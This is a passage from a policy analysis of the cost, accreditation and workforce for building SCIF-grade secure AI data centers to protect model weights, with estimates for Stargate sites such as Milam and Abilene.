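The state's record doesn't include the building's power, and published figures for the whole site conflict. OpenAI (2026) described a 1.2-gigawatt site, while SB Energy lists about 750 megawatts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* gives 857 megawatts of IT power, which is 1.2 gigawatts divided by 1.4. The best figure is probably the 753 megawatts of IT power in Quartr's summary of the filing. Added to the 50 megawatts at a smaller site in Austin, it fits the company's total of 0.8 gigawatts under construction,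 which appears in an extract from the filing in Renaissance Capital's *SB Energy*.

SB Energy doesn't appear to have published the power of the first building alone. Baxtel's *OpenAI Stargate* lists two buildings at Milam. If they have equal capacity, each serves about 377 megawatts, and a gigawatt needs about 1.5 million square feet. Cleanview, which tracks data center projects, lists the first building at 300 megawatts, which would raise the area to 1.8 million square feet per gigawatt. Dividing the first building's floor area by the whole site's 1.2 gigawatts would wrongly give less than 500,000 square feet per gigawatt, about a third of the likely figure.

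The campus could also be less dense than its first building. The Real Deal (2025) reported an early plan for 1.5 million square feet at Milam, which would be 2 million square feet per gigawatt if the campus has 753 megawatts of IT power.

Other commercial sites have as much floor space per megawatt as Oak Ridge. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings totaling up to 4 million square feet, according to the news story *Inside Stargate AI's massive Texas data center campus* (2025). Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists it at about 824 megawatts of IT power. A more conventional campus near Austin will have 535,000 square feet for 84 megawatts, according to CommercialSearch's *Sabey Completes 1st Building at Austin Data Center Campus*.

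Project Jupiter, a Stargate site in New Mexico, falls between these extremes. Baxtel lists the site's first building at 855,000 square feet, and Epoch expects four large buildings with 2.2 gigawatts of facility power. The table assumes that all four buildings are the same size and that IT power is facility power divided by 1.4.

| Site | Floor area, sq ft | IT power, MW | Sq ft per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
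| Milam, first building, at half the site's power | 548,950 | About 377 | 1.5 million |
| Milam, first building, at Cleanview's figure | 548,950 | 300 | 1.8 million |
| Project Jupiter | About 3.4 million | About 1,570 | 2.2 million |
| Oak Ridge | 329,000 | 70 to 100 | 3.3 to 4.7 million |
| Abilene | Up to 4 million | 824 | Up to 4.9 million |
| Sabey, near Austin | 535,000 | 84 | 6.4 million |

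Abilene and Milam both serve OpenAI, but one may use three times as much floor space per gigawatt as the other. An estimate for a new campus therefore has to use that campus's actual floor plan.

### The premium in dollars and as a share

The next table multiplies three of these areas by the low and high estimates of the security premium. The smallest area comes from Milam and the other two from Oak Ridge. The percentages show the premium as a share of Epoch's costs for an ordinary cluster.

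| Secure area per gigawatt | Premium per sq ft | Added cost | Share of total cost ($38 billion) | Share of non-computing cost ($12 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million sq ft | $400 | $0.6 billion | 1.6% | 5% |
| 1.5 million sq ft | $1,400 | $2.1 billion | 5.5% | 18% |
| 3.3 million sq ft | $400 | $1.3 billion | 3.5% | 11% |
| 3.3 million sq ft | $1,400 | $4.6 billion | 12% | 39% |
| 4.7 million sq ft | $400 | $1.9 billion | 4.9% | 16% |
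| 4.7 million sq ft | $1,400 | $6.6 billion | 17% | 55% |

In a middle case, 3 million square feet at $800 per square foot would cost $2.4 billion. That is about 6 percent of the cluster's total capital cost, or 20 percent of the non-computing cost.

The security premium for the first Milam building is large compared with the building's listed cost but small compared with the cost of the whole cluster. Building it to SCIF standards would add between $220 million and $769 million. The Texas record estimates the building's cost at $470 million, so security could more than double it. But that estimate can't include most of the power and cooling equipment, since Epoch's figures imply about $4.5 billion of non-computing costs for 377 megawatts. The servers and network would cost another $9.8 billion.

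The highest result in the table is unlikely. It would require every square foot of a building like Oak Ridge's, including the mechanical rooms, to be inside the perimeter and built at the price for a shielded site facing the highest threat. The premium could also fall below the table's range. If only half the floor area at Milam's density needed protection, the premium at $400 per square foot would be $0.3 billion, or 0.8 percent of the total capital cost.

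Packing more computers into each square foot can save only a limited amount of money, because the same heat still has to cross the perimeter. In the earlier illustration, a shielded 100-megawatt hall had 6,000 pipe openings at $1,000 to $10,000 each. A gigawatt would need ten times as many, which would cost $60 million to $600 million whatever the floor area. This cost is in addition to the $400 to $1,400 per square foot, and adding $600 million would double the cheapest result in the table.

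Capital cost also overstates the burden somewhat, because a building outlasts its chips. Epoch AI's annual cost model spreads capital over each asset's life as a yearly charge that includes a return on the investment. The charge is 24 percent of the purchase price for servers and networks, and 13 percent for facilities. At 13 percent, a premium of $0.6 billion to $6.6 billion would cost about $80 million to $860 million a year. Epoch puts the annual cost of a gigawatt of IT power at $8.5 billion, including electricity and staff, so the premium would add about 1 to 10 percent. This assumes that the perimeter needs no major rebuilding when the chips change.

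### What would narrow the range

The price per square foot affects the premium slightly more than the floor area does. Going from the lowest price in the table to the highest multiplies the premium by 3.5, and going from the smallest area to the largest multiplies it by 3.1.

Shielding and supervision account for much of the uncertainty in price. Over 3.3 million square feet, the Corps of Engineers' figure of $410 per square foot for shielding comes to $1.35 billion, and the gap of $355 per square foot between the two low-threat estimates of supervision comes to about $1.2 billion. An emissions test on a few working racks and a bid from a firm that supervises secure construction would therefore be worth paying for before anyone refines the estimates of smaller costs, such as wallboard.

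Floor area is easier to control. Securing a campus as dense as Milam instead of one as spread out as Abilene would save about $1.4 billion per gigawatt at $400 per square foot, and about $4.8 billion at $1,400. Some of the saving would go on denser electrical and cooling equipment, but a lab that expects to need a secure site has good reason to choose a compact design from the start.

The cost of the cluster has less effect on the share. Replacing Epoch's $12 billion of construction costs with SB Energy's $20 billion would lower secure construction's share of the total from about 1.6–17 percent to about 1.3–14 percent.

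### Comparison with ordinary security budgets

Published estimates of security's share of AI capital spending are scarce. The closest figure comes from the Security Industry Association (2025), which puts data center security budgets at about 5 percent of total build costs. The association is a trade group for companies that sell security products, and it complains that owners cut these budgets under pressure, so it has little reason to exaggerate what they already spend.

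"Build costs" probably excludes the servers. In that case, the ordinary security budget is 5 percent of Epoch's $12 billion, or $600 million per gigawatt. That happens to match the lowest premium in the table, and the highest is 11 times as much. If the term included the servers, the ordinary budget would be $1.9 billion, which seems like a lot to spend on cameras, fences and access control.

The ordinary security budget and the SCIF premium overlap a little, since a secure campus could use an ordinary campus's fence and gates. But a normal data center has no sound-rated walls or cleared observers watching the builders, so most of the premium would be an added cost. On these figures, even a cheap secure campus would spend roughly twice as much on physical security as an ordinary one.

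### What a delay would cost

Chips lose value while they sit idle because better ones keep arriving. If a company writes off $26 billion of hardware evenly over five years, each month costs it about $430 million. Using Epoch's older figure of $30 billion, the monthly cost would be $500 million.

This leaves out the building and the cost of the money tied up in both the building and the hardware. At Epoch's yearly rates, $26 billion of hardware costs $6.2 billion a year and $12 billion of construction costs $1.6 billion. A finished gigawatt cluster that can't operate therefore costs about $650 million a month, before electricity. At that rate, the lowest premium in the table equals the cost of less than one month's delay, the $2.4 billion middle case equals a little under four months, and the highest equals about ten.

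Rents give a rough check on the building's part of the loss. Haaland (2026), in *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center*, quotes the company as expecting about $2.5 billion in rent over 15 years for its Austin site, which has about 50 megawatts of IT power. At that rate, a gigawatt would rent for about $280 million a month without servers. This is about twice the $130 million a month from Epoch's figures, but it includes the landlord's profit, and a small site may cost more per megawatt. A lab that paid this rent while its own chips lost $430 million a month would lose about $710 million a month in total.

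The annual cost also depends on how long the chips last. Epoch's model gives $13 billion a year if IT equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. Leaving chips unused is therefore more expensive when they become obsolete faster.

These sums overstate the loss if the owner knows about the delay early enough. A company can then order chips later or install them at another site, and lose only the use of the building, which costs roughly $130 million to $280 million a month. Epoch finds that the price of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat, so a later purchase might buy a more efficient chip for about the same money. The delay is expensive when the building unexpectedly fails an inspection after the chips have arrived and no other site has spare power for them.

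The sums understate the loss if the cluster would have earned more than it cost. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt US data center more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5 percent of its value. For ten such data centers, the loss would be more than $5 billion, or about $420 million per month of delay. That is below the $650 million estimate, though the Carnegie model covers a general investment and doesn't value a lead in AI research. A lab that expected its models to speed up their own development could value a lost month far more highly. But the lab could also have trained the same model elsewhere with less security, so a careful estimate would count only the work that had to wait.

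An owner has reason to spend more on the building if doing so shortens delays. If spending $100 million on extra cleared observers or a second inspection team let a finished gigawatt cluster start one month sooner, the owner would come out about $550 million ahead, unless the chips could be used elsewhere in the meantime.

### Costs outside the construction sum

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists hardware, software, personnel and facilities as areas where closing security gaps would take substantial investment, but it doesn't give amounts. The premium in the table covers only the facility, and some of the other costs could be larger. The examples below use invented quantities to compare the likely size of these costs.

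Guards would cost little compared with a gigawatt of chips. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five full-time guards, allowing for leave. Twenty posts would need 100 guards, who at $150,000 each would cost $15 million a year, less than 0.2 percent of the $8.5 billion annual cost that Epoch estimates. If staff had to wait months for approval before starting work, the delay would add to the cost of the background checks.

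Verified components could add much more. A company worried about tampering might pay for inspections, trusted suppliers or custom parts. If these raised the $26 billion hardware price by 5 percent, they would add $1.3 billion, and the company would pay again with each new generation of chips.

Separate networks can also mean a lab needs more computers. Under the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, a lab needs separate machines to serve its customers and can't easily move work between the two sets. If the split meant buying 5 percent more capacity, the extra 50 megawatts would cost $1.9 billion at Epoch's rate.

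Lower utilization would be harder to see in a budget. The Weight Enclave's rules on code would slow researchers down, and broken servers might wait longer for a technician with the right access. If these delays reduced the cluster's useful work by 5 percent, the lab would lose about $425 million of computing a year, or $2.1 billion over five years. That five-year loss is close to the middle estimate for the building itself. A lab could reduce the loss by testing its procedures on a small secure cluster before committing to a large one.

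## Who accredits a secure site, and could a private AI lab get accreditation?

An accrediting official in the US intelligence community decides whether a SCIF passes. The Defense Intelligence Agency, for example, accredits SCIFs for contractors, who must then follow the rules in the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5105.21-V2* (2012). A private lab that only wants to guard its own weights has no way to apply. It could win a classified contract, which might allow part of its site to be accredited, or it could approve the building itself, as the draft SL5 standard proposes. A lab would want to know early who will decide, because a finished gigawatt cluster that can't operate costs its owner about $650 million a month, by the earlier estimate.

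### Finding a sponsor

A contractor's SCIF begins with classified work that the government wants done. The company needs a facility clearance, which makes the company as a whole eligible to receive classified information, and an accredited building to keep that information in. It can't apply for the clearance on its own, because the government customer or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor it, according to *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a primer from the law firm site Cooley GO.

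The sponsor sends a request to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which can reject it. DCSA's *Submitting a Sponsorship Request* requires the company to have a legitimate need for classified information to perform a classified contract. The federal regulation, available in the eCFR, also accepts a foreign government's requirement. A company that only wants to protect its own secrets does not qualify under either test.

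*Getting a Facility Clearance*, an article on a job board for cleared workers, quotes a rule that lets sponsors put companies forward for a clearance while they are still competing for a contract. A lab could therefore start early, but it would still need an agency that wanted its services. The agency also has to support the building itself, by demonstrating the need for access and then advising on design and construction, according to Adamo Security's *An overview of what’s required for the construction of a SCIF*.

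### Approval before construction

The accrediting official approves the design concept, the construction security plan and the final design before construction starts. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5105.21-V3* calls an early step for contractors "concept validation". The National Counterintelligence and Security Center advises owners to take their security plans to the official before they design the building, order materials or sign contracts. An owner who orders materials first may have to pay for a redesign.

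The official can learn most of what they need to know from the *SCIF Pre-Construction Checklist*, a 20-page form from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). It asks whether the SCIF will fill the building or only part of it, who will own the construction companies, what clearances the workers will have, and how the owner will search people and materials. An owner can mark an answer as unknown. The official must approve any foreign-owned builder and any worker who is neither a US citizen nor a "U.S. person".

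Some of the questions would be awkward for an AI lab. If the SCIF shares a building with other space, the applicant has to state on the form whether foreign nationals will work there, and whether any of them could touch the SCIF's walls, floor or ceiling from outside. Permanent US residents count as foreign nationals for this purpose. A lab with an international research staff would probably have to answer yes, unless it put the secure area in a separate building.

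The site security manager, who runs security during construction, writes the construction security plan in consultation with the accrediting official. The plan covers, for example, identity checks, random searches, vehicle inspections and the handling of drawings. The owner can't award the construction contract until the official has approved the plan. A developer that normally hires a builder before settling the details would have to reverse that order.

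Once work begins, the manager inspects the site and must report any violation of the plan to the official within three business days. The official may also require construction surveillance technicians, who are trained to watch workers and materials. Neither the technicians nor the manager may work under the general contractor, because the contractor would then be paying the people who check its work.

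### The TEMPEST review and the final decision

The accrediting official usually sends the owner's TEMPEST checklist to the certified TEMPEST technical authority, the government's specialist on emanations. According to *Overview of ICD/ICS 705*, slides from the Society of American Military Engineers, the official finishes reviewing the other documents only after the specialist is satisfied.

In addition to approved drawings, ODNI's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (ICS 705-2, 2016) requires the specialist to verify the countermeasures. The accrediting official or a deputy inspects the site before final accreditation and can order a separate search for hidden listening devices. That search could be a large job in a data hall with thousands of pipes and cables.

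The owner also has to submit a fixed facility checklist, which describes the finished building in detail. For example, it must record how the builders attached any steel mesh to the studs. The mesh is behind wallboard by the time of the inspection, so the official depends on records made during construction. The rest of the file contains the operating procedures, emergency plans, construction security plan and any requests for waivers. A project can fail at this stage because the building doesn't meet the requirements or because the owner lacks the records to prove that it does.

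If the official is satisfied, the owner receives a letter of accreditation. The letter identifies the site, states whether the SCIF has open or closed storage and whether people may discuss secrets inside, and lists any waivers. The official can also grant interim accreditation, which may allow the owner to move equipment in before the final decision.

An operator must wait for accreditation before installing classified servers. This is a minor inconvenience for an office with two racks, but at a gigawatt site it could leave a very large number of servers in storage. Accrediting one hall at a time would shorten the wait, but builders would then be working beside an operating SCIF, and the site would need barriers to separate them from it.

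### What a classified contract would open

A classified contract would give a lab access to people and information it can't easily get otherwise. An experienced accrediting official would review its plans, and a TEMPEST specialist would assess its equipment. The government could also share classified threat assessments with the lab's cleared staff.

The purpose of the accreditation would be to protect the intelligence involved in the contract. An agency that hired a lab to run a model on intelligence reports could justify a secure room with some servers, but it would have much more trouble justifying 2 million square feet of data halls used almost entirely for commercial work. None of the ICD 705 documents sets a maximum size, so the limit would depend on how large a request the sponsor was willing to defend.

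A contract to train the frontier model itself would be a better basis for accrediting a whole cluster. But if the training data included classified intelligence, the government would probably treat the resulting weights as classified. The lab then couldn't sell access to the model or let uncleared researchers experiment on it. Clearances generally go only to US citizens, so some of the people who built the model might lose access to it.

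Accreditation may also last no longer than the contract. A 2022 revision of the accreditation standard added an expiration date where one applies, according to Adamo Security's *What’s different in ICS 705-02, released in early 2022*. The date is based on when the contract is expected to end, and an owner who wants an extension must ask at least 30 days beforehand. A lab that spent $2.4 billion on secure construction, the middle estimate from the previous section, would take a considerable risk if its accreditation depended on a three-year contract.

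After a classified contract ended, the lab would keep much of the physical protection but lose its accreditation and the government's regular checks. For a company that mainly wants to protect its own model weights, a small classified contract may be most useful as training. Its staff could build one accredited room, learn how officials judge the work, and apply the lessons to the rest of the campus.

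### When agencies accept each other's SCIFs

Reciprocity means one intelligence agency accepts a SCIF that another has accredited, without repeating the whole process. ICS 705-2 requires all intelligence agencies to do this if the SCIF has no waivers. The visiting agency still needs a co-use agreement with the host, which sets out who is responsible for what. If it wants to use the host's computers, the official responsible for those computers has to agree.

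Waivers, including those to exceed the standard, are the main reason reciprocity fails. If an AI site's accrediting official needed a waiver to require some of the SL5 draft's additional protections, other agencies would no longer have to accept the site automatically, even though it was harder to break into.

A visiting agency that needs open storage also can't use a closed-storage SCIF as it is, and normally has to pay for any changes. Staff without access to the visitor's program must be unable to see or overhear its work. At a contractor's SCIF, each new contract or proposal needs its own co-use agreement with an end date, so a lab couldn't use one agency's accreditation to take on work for all the others.

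Facility clearances have a similar rule. Agencies shouldn't repeat each other's reviews of a company, but the regulation allows a repeat review when one agency can't accept another's decision.

Fisher (2026), in *Modernizing the Secure Area*, reports that a January 2025 memorandum from the Director of National Intelligence requires every SCIF in the United States to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028. If agencies enforce the deadline, old buildings may become less of an obstacle, because fewer sites should have exceptions left over from earlier standards. Fisher, who manages facility security at Honeywell Aerospace, says the memo alarmed defense contractors because they have to upgrade their older rooms quickly. An AI lab seeking accreditation before 2029 would compete with these contractors for officials' attention.

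### A company that accredits itself

Under the SL5 draft, the company's chief security officer or site security manager accredits the site instead of a government official. The lab doesn't need a sponsor or have to wait for an agency, and it can accredit a site that does only commercial work. It can also adapt rules written for offices to a building full of servers. These advantages help with the SL5 Task Force's goal of reaching SL5 within six months of a decision to do so, since finding a sponsor could take much of that time.

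In an appendix, Thiergart and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether private self-certification "provides meaningful security assurance compared to government accreditation". I think they are right to worry, mostly because of the incentives. Suppose the chief security officer finds a badly sealed wall after the chips have arrived. Refusing accreditation could cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars a month. Approving the building would cost it nothing unless someone exploited the wall, and the company might never find out if that happened.

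The company has reason to be careful, because it would lose valuable property in a theft. But if a stolen model strengthened a hostile state, other people would bear much of the harm, while the company would bear nearly all the cost of a delay. A government official also faces pressure to finish projects, but doesn't answer to the company that owns the chips.

The site security manager is a particularly weak choice. Under ICD 705, the manager writes the construction security plan and someone else approves it. Giving the manager the final decision on accreditation would remove that check. A lab could follow the draft and still keep the roles separate by leaving accreditation to the chief security officer, who could report refusals directly to the board.

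A company that accredits itself may also lack access to the government's threat assessments or emission limits, and it has no TEMPEST technical authority of its own. Even a conscientious officer could therefore approve a hall that a government specialist would reject. Former accrediting officials could help as consultants, though they couldn't share classified information with uncleared staff.

At leased sites such as Milam, either the lab's officer or the landlord's could decide on accreditation. The lab's officer seems the better choice because the lab has more reason to protect the weights, but the landlord controls the builders and their records. The lease would therefore have to give the lab the right to inspect and reject the work before the walls are closed.

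A self-accredited site wouldn't qualify for reciprocity, so no agency would have to accept it for classified work. The closest precedent for converting such a site into a SCIF is the special access program facility (SAPF), a secure site that the Defense Department uses for its most restricted programs. If a SAPF was built to the ICD 705 specification, an accrediting official can convert it to a SCIF after reviewing its documents. The official may refuse if the documents are incomplete or the site has waivers.

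Private AI sites have no such route. If the government created one, it would probably ask for the same records, and a lab could keep them from the start at little extra cost. Years later, the lab couldn't photograph the inside of a wall without opening it.

### Standards for unclassified AI data centers

An independent certificate would resolve much of the objection to self-accreditation, but none of the standards now being developed appears to offer one for a hardened AI site.

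The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian US agency, has begun work on AI data center security. Its draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. It came out in July and was open for public comment until September 25. It covers threats such as stolen models, tampered firmware and malicious insiders, including autonomous AI agents.

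The draft covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, the supply chain and personnel to a related effort. Private companies may use the draft voluntarily. It is an analysis meant to prepare for later guidelines, so it doesn't list requirements that an inspector could check a site against.

One of its recommendations, "verification by design," could help a future certifier. It means building tests and compliance checks into a data center from the beginning, so that the site continuously produces evidence of how well its protections work. An outside inspector could then examine months of records as well as the condition of the site on the day of a visit. But the company would still control the equipment that produced those records, so someone independent would need to check that equipment too.

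The related effort may be the framework from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that works with AI companies. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop (NIST, 2026) lists a talk by Tomlinson of CAISI on an "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework". He also chaired the session on construction and physical security, which suggests that CAISI is thinking about buildings. CAISI doesn't appear to have published the framework, so it isn't clear whether outside inspectors would have a role.

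The same agenda lists a talk on a "RAND SL3 Standard". Level 3 in RAND's five-level scheme is meant to stop criminal groups and malicious insiders, and falls well short of stopping a state's top-priority operations. A site at that level probably wouldn't need SCIF construction, and more companies could afford to comply. Enough demand might support a market for independent inspectors. RAND doesn't appear to have published this standard either.

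A third talk, by Luis Cosio of the SL5 Task Force, was about "AI705", an adaptation of ICD 705 for secure work areas and emanation protection at AI data centers. AI705 comes closest to the missing building standard. If it keeps the accreditation rule from the March draft, the company will still inspect itself.

Existing certificates don't fill the gap, according to a February 2026 analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank. FAI examined widely used standards, including ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, for which companies already hire outside auditors. It found that these standards work well in the environments they were designed for, which don't include AI training. They don't adequately protect checkpoints, the copies of a model that a lab saves during training, and they rarely require enough protection against emanations. A lab could therefore pass a SOC 2 audit in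 a building that any accrediting official would reject.

FAI recommends adapting NIST's catalog of security controls, as Thiergart and colleagues did in structuring the SL5 draft. FAI's near-term recommendations don't include a certifying body. Agreement on the controls probably has to come first, since two inspectors using different lists could reach opposite conclusions about the same site.

The SL5 draft already requires outside testing of network encryptors, which must be validated under FIPS 140-3, a federal standard for cryptographic products. Independent laboratories test the products, and a government program reviews the results. A similar arrangement for buildings could work if the inspectors were independent of both the AI lab and its builder and could refuse a certificate. They could check walls, alarms and construction records against a public standard. Checking TEMPEST protections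 would be harder, since private inspectors would probably need the government's help.

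## Are there enough cleared builders and inspectors?

The owner of a secure AI campus in the United States could probably find enough builders, because most of the people who build a SCIF there don't need a clearance. They generally have to be US citizens or permanent residents, and the accrediting official decides how closely they must be supervised. Shortages are more likely among the smaller groups who install shielding and alarms, watch the work and approve the result. If the owner wanted a clearance for every worker inside the perimeter, finding enough builders would be much harder.

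### Who needs a clearance

*NAVFAC Washington CM Training* (Cofer and Rau, 2022) sets out the rules for the Navy's own projects. Inside the United States, US companies do the work, using citizens or, with the accrediting official's approval, other "U.S. persons", who are mainly permanent residents. The site security manager gets a list of everyone who will work on the secure area, checks their details and can turn people away. These checks are much less thorough than a clearance investigation. But alarm installers must be citizens whom the government has formally judged trustworthy.

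The general contractor often doesn't need a clearance either. The government's threat ratings for foreign sites are secret, but a builder only needs to know which walls and locks the rating requires. Drawings that identify a SCIF are "controlled unclassified information", which contractors have to protect but can read without a clearance. A cleared contractor is most useful for work inside an operating SCIF, or on a project whose documents are classified.

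| Group | What they do | Usual requirement at a US site |
|---|---|---|
| General contractor and building trades | Build the shell, walls, power and cooling | US company using citizens or other U.S. persons |
| Shielding installers | Fit foil, shielded doors, power filters and waveguides | Same as other builders, plus specialist experience |
| Alarm installers | Install and test intrusion detection | Citizens whom the government has judged trustworthy |
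| Construction surveillance technicians | Watch workers and inspect spaces before they close | A clearance, where the official requires technicians at all |
| TEMPEST authorities | Decide what protection a site needs against emanations | Government specialists |
| Accrediting officials | Approve the plans and the finished site | Government officials |

The rules are tighter abroad. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires Secret clearances for finishing work in countries where the technical threat is low or medium, and Top Secret clearances where it is higher. It doesn't require surveillance technicians if the contractor's workers hold Top Secret clearances, so clearing workers can partly substitute for watching them. A lab that expects an attack by a top-tier state might want one or the other in the United States, even though the rules there require neither.

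Without a classified contract, a lab couldn't put its builders forward for government clearances, so it would have to rely on its own checks. Thiergart and colleagues describe their private vetting scheme as the strongest feasible approximation of a government clearance, but they list as an open question whether it is strong enough for SL5. They designed it for employees with access to models. Vetting tradespeople such as electricians is a different problem, because each will be on site for only a few months and there could be thousands of them.

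### How a site is watched during construction

Construction surveillance technicians do part of a guard's job and part of a building inspector's. They screen people at the gate, follow uncleared workers around the site and look for anything that doesn't match the approved drawings. Day & Zimmermann, a contractor that hires them, also has them carry out "close-in" inspections of walls, concrete pours and raised floors. These happen just before builders close up a space, which is the last easy chance to find a device inside it.

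Foreign sites have further controls that a cautious lab could copy. Uncleared workers provide fingerprints and personal details where local law allows, and everyone attends a security briefing before entering. If someone leaves the project under unusual circumstances, the site security manager reports it to the accrediting official, who looks for signs of espionage.

Choosing materials at random, one of these controls, wouldn't work well at an AI campus. Abroad, cleared Americans can pick SCIF materials at random from a general stock, so that anyone who tampers with a pallet of wallboard can't know where it will end up. They may take up to 35 percent of the stock in lower-threat countries and 25 percent elsewhere, or more if they can inspect every item. In the earlier example of a campus with 3 million square feet of buildings, the halls and offices inside the perimeter made up 73 percent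 of the floor area. To stay within the 35 percent limit, the owner would have to order more than twice as much wallboard as the campus needed. Inspecting the materials, or guarding them all the way from the factory, would make more sense.

Finishing work gets more attention than foundations. For projects abroad, a second briefing by the same Navy specialists, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) and Special Access Program Facilities (SAPF)* (Cofer and Rau, 2022), separates finishing work from general construction. General construction covers site work, utilities, foundations, the structure and the outer shell, but not doors into the secure area or utility lines that cross its perimeter. Finishing work covers partitions, ceilings, insulation, furnishings, and mechanical and electrical services.

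The likely reason is that finishers work close to where the secrets will be, often know what each room is for, and can hide a device near a power supply, behind a surface nobody will open again. Foundations are farther from the equipment and mostly solid, but they still carry some risk because nobody can search a slab once the concrete has set. At foreign sites, someone has to watch while workers fill any trench containing utility lines.

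This distinction helps less in a data hall than in an office. Under the Navy's definition, finishing work includes most of what makes a data hall expensive to build, such as the power distribution, cooling pipes, cabling and controls. The electricians and pipefitters who install them probably make up much of the workforce, so an owner who planned to clear or watch only the finishers could end up having to do so for most of the people inside the building.

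Inspecting the perimeter takes fewer people than watching the workforce. The Navy requires a joint inspection at least every two weeks, and weekly in the last month before acceptance tests. The 1,000-foot-square hall described earlier has 2.12 million square feet of walls, floor and ceiling. If builders finished that surface evenly over a year, they would complete about 82,000 square feet every two weeks. An inspector who could check 5,000 square feet a day, an invented rate, would need about 16 working days to cover that area, so two full-time inspectors could keep up with one hall.

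### How many observers a campus would need

The only published observation rates are the 9, 12.5 and 25 percent in an expired costing worksheet from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers. The Corps tied these rates to threat categories that the ICD 705 specification uses for sites outside the United States, but applied the 9 percent rate to its American example. The Navy's trainers say that surveillance technicians and cleared guards are not normally required in the United States, so an ordinary American project might have no full-time observers.

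The Corps didn't explain what the percentages measure. The earlier cost estimate treated them as observers' hours divided by builders' hours, which equals observers per builder if everyone works the same shifts. That reading gives plausible ratios for watching a crew: one observer for every 11 builders at the lowest rate, one for every eight at the middle rate and one for every four at the highest.

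The percentage could also be the share of working time during which somebody watches each crew. If one observer can watch ten people at once, the project would then need a tenth as many observers. The worksheet's costs don't show which reading is right. The highest observation rate is 2.8 times the lowest, but its cost factor is only 1.8 times the lowest rate's, so the factor probably covers more than observers. The worksheet also expands "CST" as "Construction Security Team", which might include guards and escorts as well as surveillance technicians.

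Suppose a large campus has 5,000 construction workers at its peak, a round number chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The table shows how many observers it would need if all 5,000, 2,000, or only 500 of them worked inside the secure area. The figures after the slash use the second reading, with one observer for each crew of ten.

| Workers inside the secure area | At 9 percent | At 12.5 percent | At 25 percent |
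|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 450 / 45 | 625 / 63 | 1,250 / 125 |
| 2,000 | 180 / 18 | 250 / 25 | 500 / 50 |
| 500 | 45 / 5 | 63 / 6 | 125 / 13 |

Estimates of the number of observers needed range from 5 to 1,250. Most of that spread comes from what the accrediting official means by observation and how many people work inside the perimeter, both of which an owner can find out or control. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center sets no ratio for foreign sites. The number of technicians there depends on the project's floor area and scope, and the site security manager sets the number of escorts case by case.

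The difficulty would be finding several hundred suitable observers for one site at the same time. Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. At $150,000 each, the figure used earlier for guards, 450 observers would cost about $68 million a year, while a finished gigawatt cluster that can't operate loses almost ten times that amount in a month.

### Evidence of a shortage

Job advertisements show what employers want in a surveillance technician. Their standards vary a great deal:

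- General Dynamics' *Construction Surveillance Technician* advertises a post for someone with at least a year of related experience. Applicants can start with an interim Secret clearance, which the government grants before it finishes its investigation, but must be able to obtain a Top Secret one with a polygraph.
- An employer recruiting through Hiring Our Heroes for a site in Cheyenne will teach ICD 705 to people who understand construction and can read blueprints. They must already have an active Secret clearance.
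- A listing on ClearanceJobs for sites in Manassas, Columbus and Phoenix wants at least five years' experience and a Secret clearance.
- An advertisement copied by the job aggregator Hirebase requires State Department certification or its equivalent, plus an active Top Secret clearance with a polygraph.

The job posts in Cheyenne, Manassas, Columbus and Phoenix show that some customers in the United States do require technicians, whatever the Navy's usual practice. Employers' willingness to train newcomers could mean that technicians are scarce. But the Cheyenne employer expects people to move there and pays no travel costs or daily allowance, which suggests it isn't desperate to hire. The advertisements suggest that clearances are harder to find than skills, since an employer can teach the work but can't issue a clearance.

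Area Development predicted in early 2025 that defense contractors would compete harder for SCIF labor, materials and consultants as they upgraded old rooms to meet new rules. The article gives no workforce figures and recommends hiring consultants, so it warrants the same caution as a vendor's claim. Still, it is reasonable to expect upgrades to increase competition, and these contractors would need the same shielding installers and accrediting officials as an AI project seeking accreditation.

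TEMPEST authorities could be harder to find than any of these. By 2022, Cofer and Rau had noticed that more projects needed countermeasures beyond separating red and black wiring, and a TEMPEST authority has to review each project individually. These authorities work for the government, so a lab can't get more of them by raising pay.

Waiting times for approval matter more for builders than for permanent staff because builders are replaced more often. Suppose the secure area needs 2,000 workers throughout a two-year project, and each stays for six months. The owner would have to vet about 8,000 people. If approval also took six months, around 2,000 people would be waiting at any moment, as many as were working. Few electricians would turn down other jobs for half a year to wait for this one. Interim approvals would help, but they would let people in before their checks were finished.

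Even private vetting, at ten hours per person, would take 80,000 hours for 8,000 workers, or about 22 full-time investigators working for two years. All these figures are illustrative, but they show why the peak workforce understates the amount of vetting needed.

### What the Air Force asks of workers on its bases

Putting a campus on a military base might not solve the problem, even though the base already controls who gets in. In October 2025, the Air Force offered land for AI data centers at five bases: Arnold in Tennessee, Edwards in California, Davis-Monthan in Arizona, Robins in Georgia and McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey. Private companies would finance, build and run the sites, mainly for commercial customers.

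The U.S. Air Force plans to move base fences where it can so that data center builders and operators don't have to pass through base security every day or undergo background checks, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*. The data center would then have its own entrance outside the base's perimeter. Where that isn't feasible, workers will have to meet the base's security requirements. The FAQ doesn't list those requirements, but permission to enter a base is not a security clearance.

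Moving a military base's fence so that the data center sits outside it makes hiring easier but gives up part of the benefit of building on the base. Under the ICD 705 specification, a military base with a dedicated response force counts as security in depth. A data center outside the new fence might not qualify. The owner could still qualify by building its own fenced compound, but it could do that on any other land. A lab that wants a base for the security should therefore ask where the fence will go before it signs a lease.

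### Reducing the need for cleared workers

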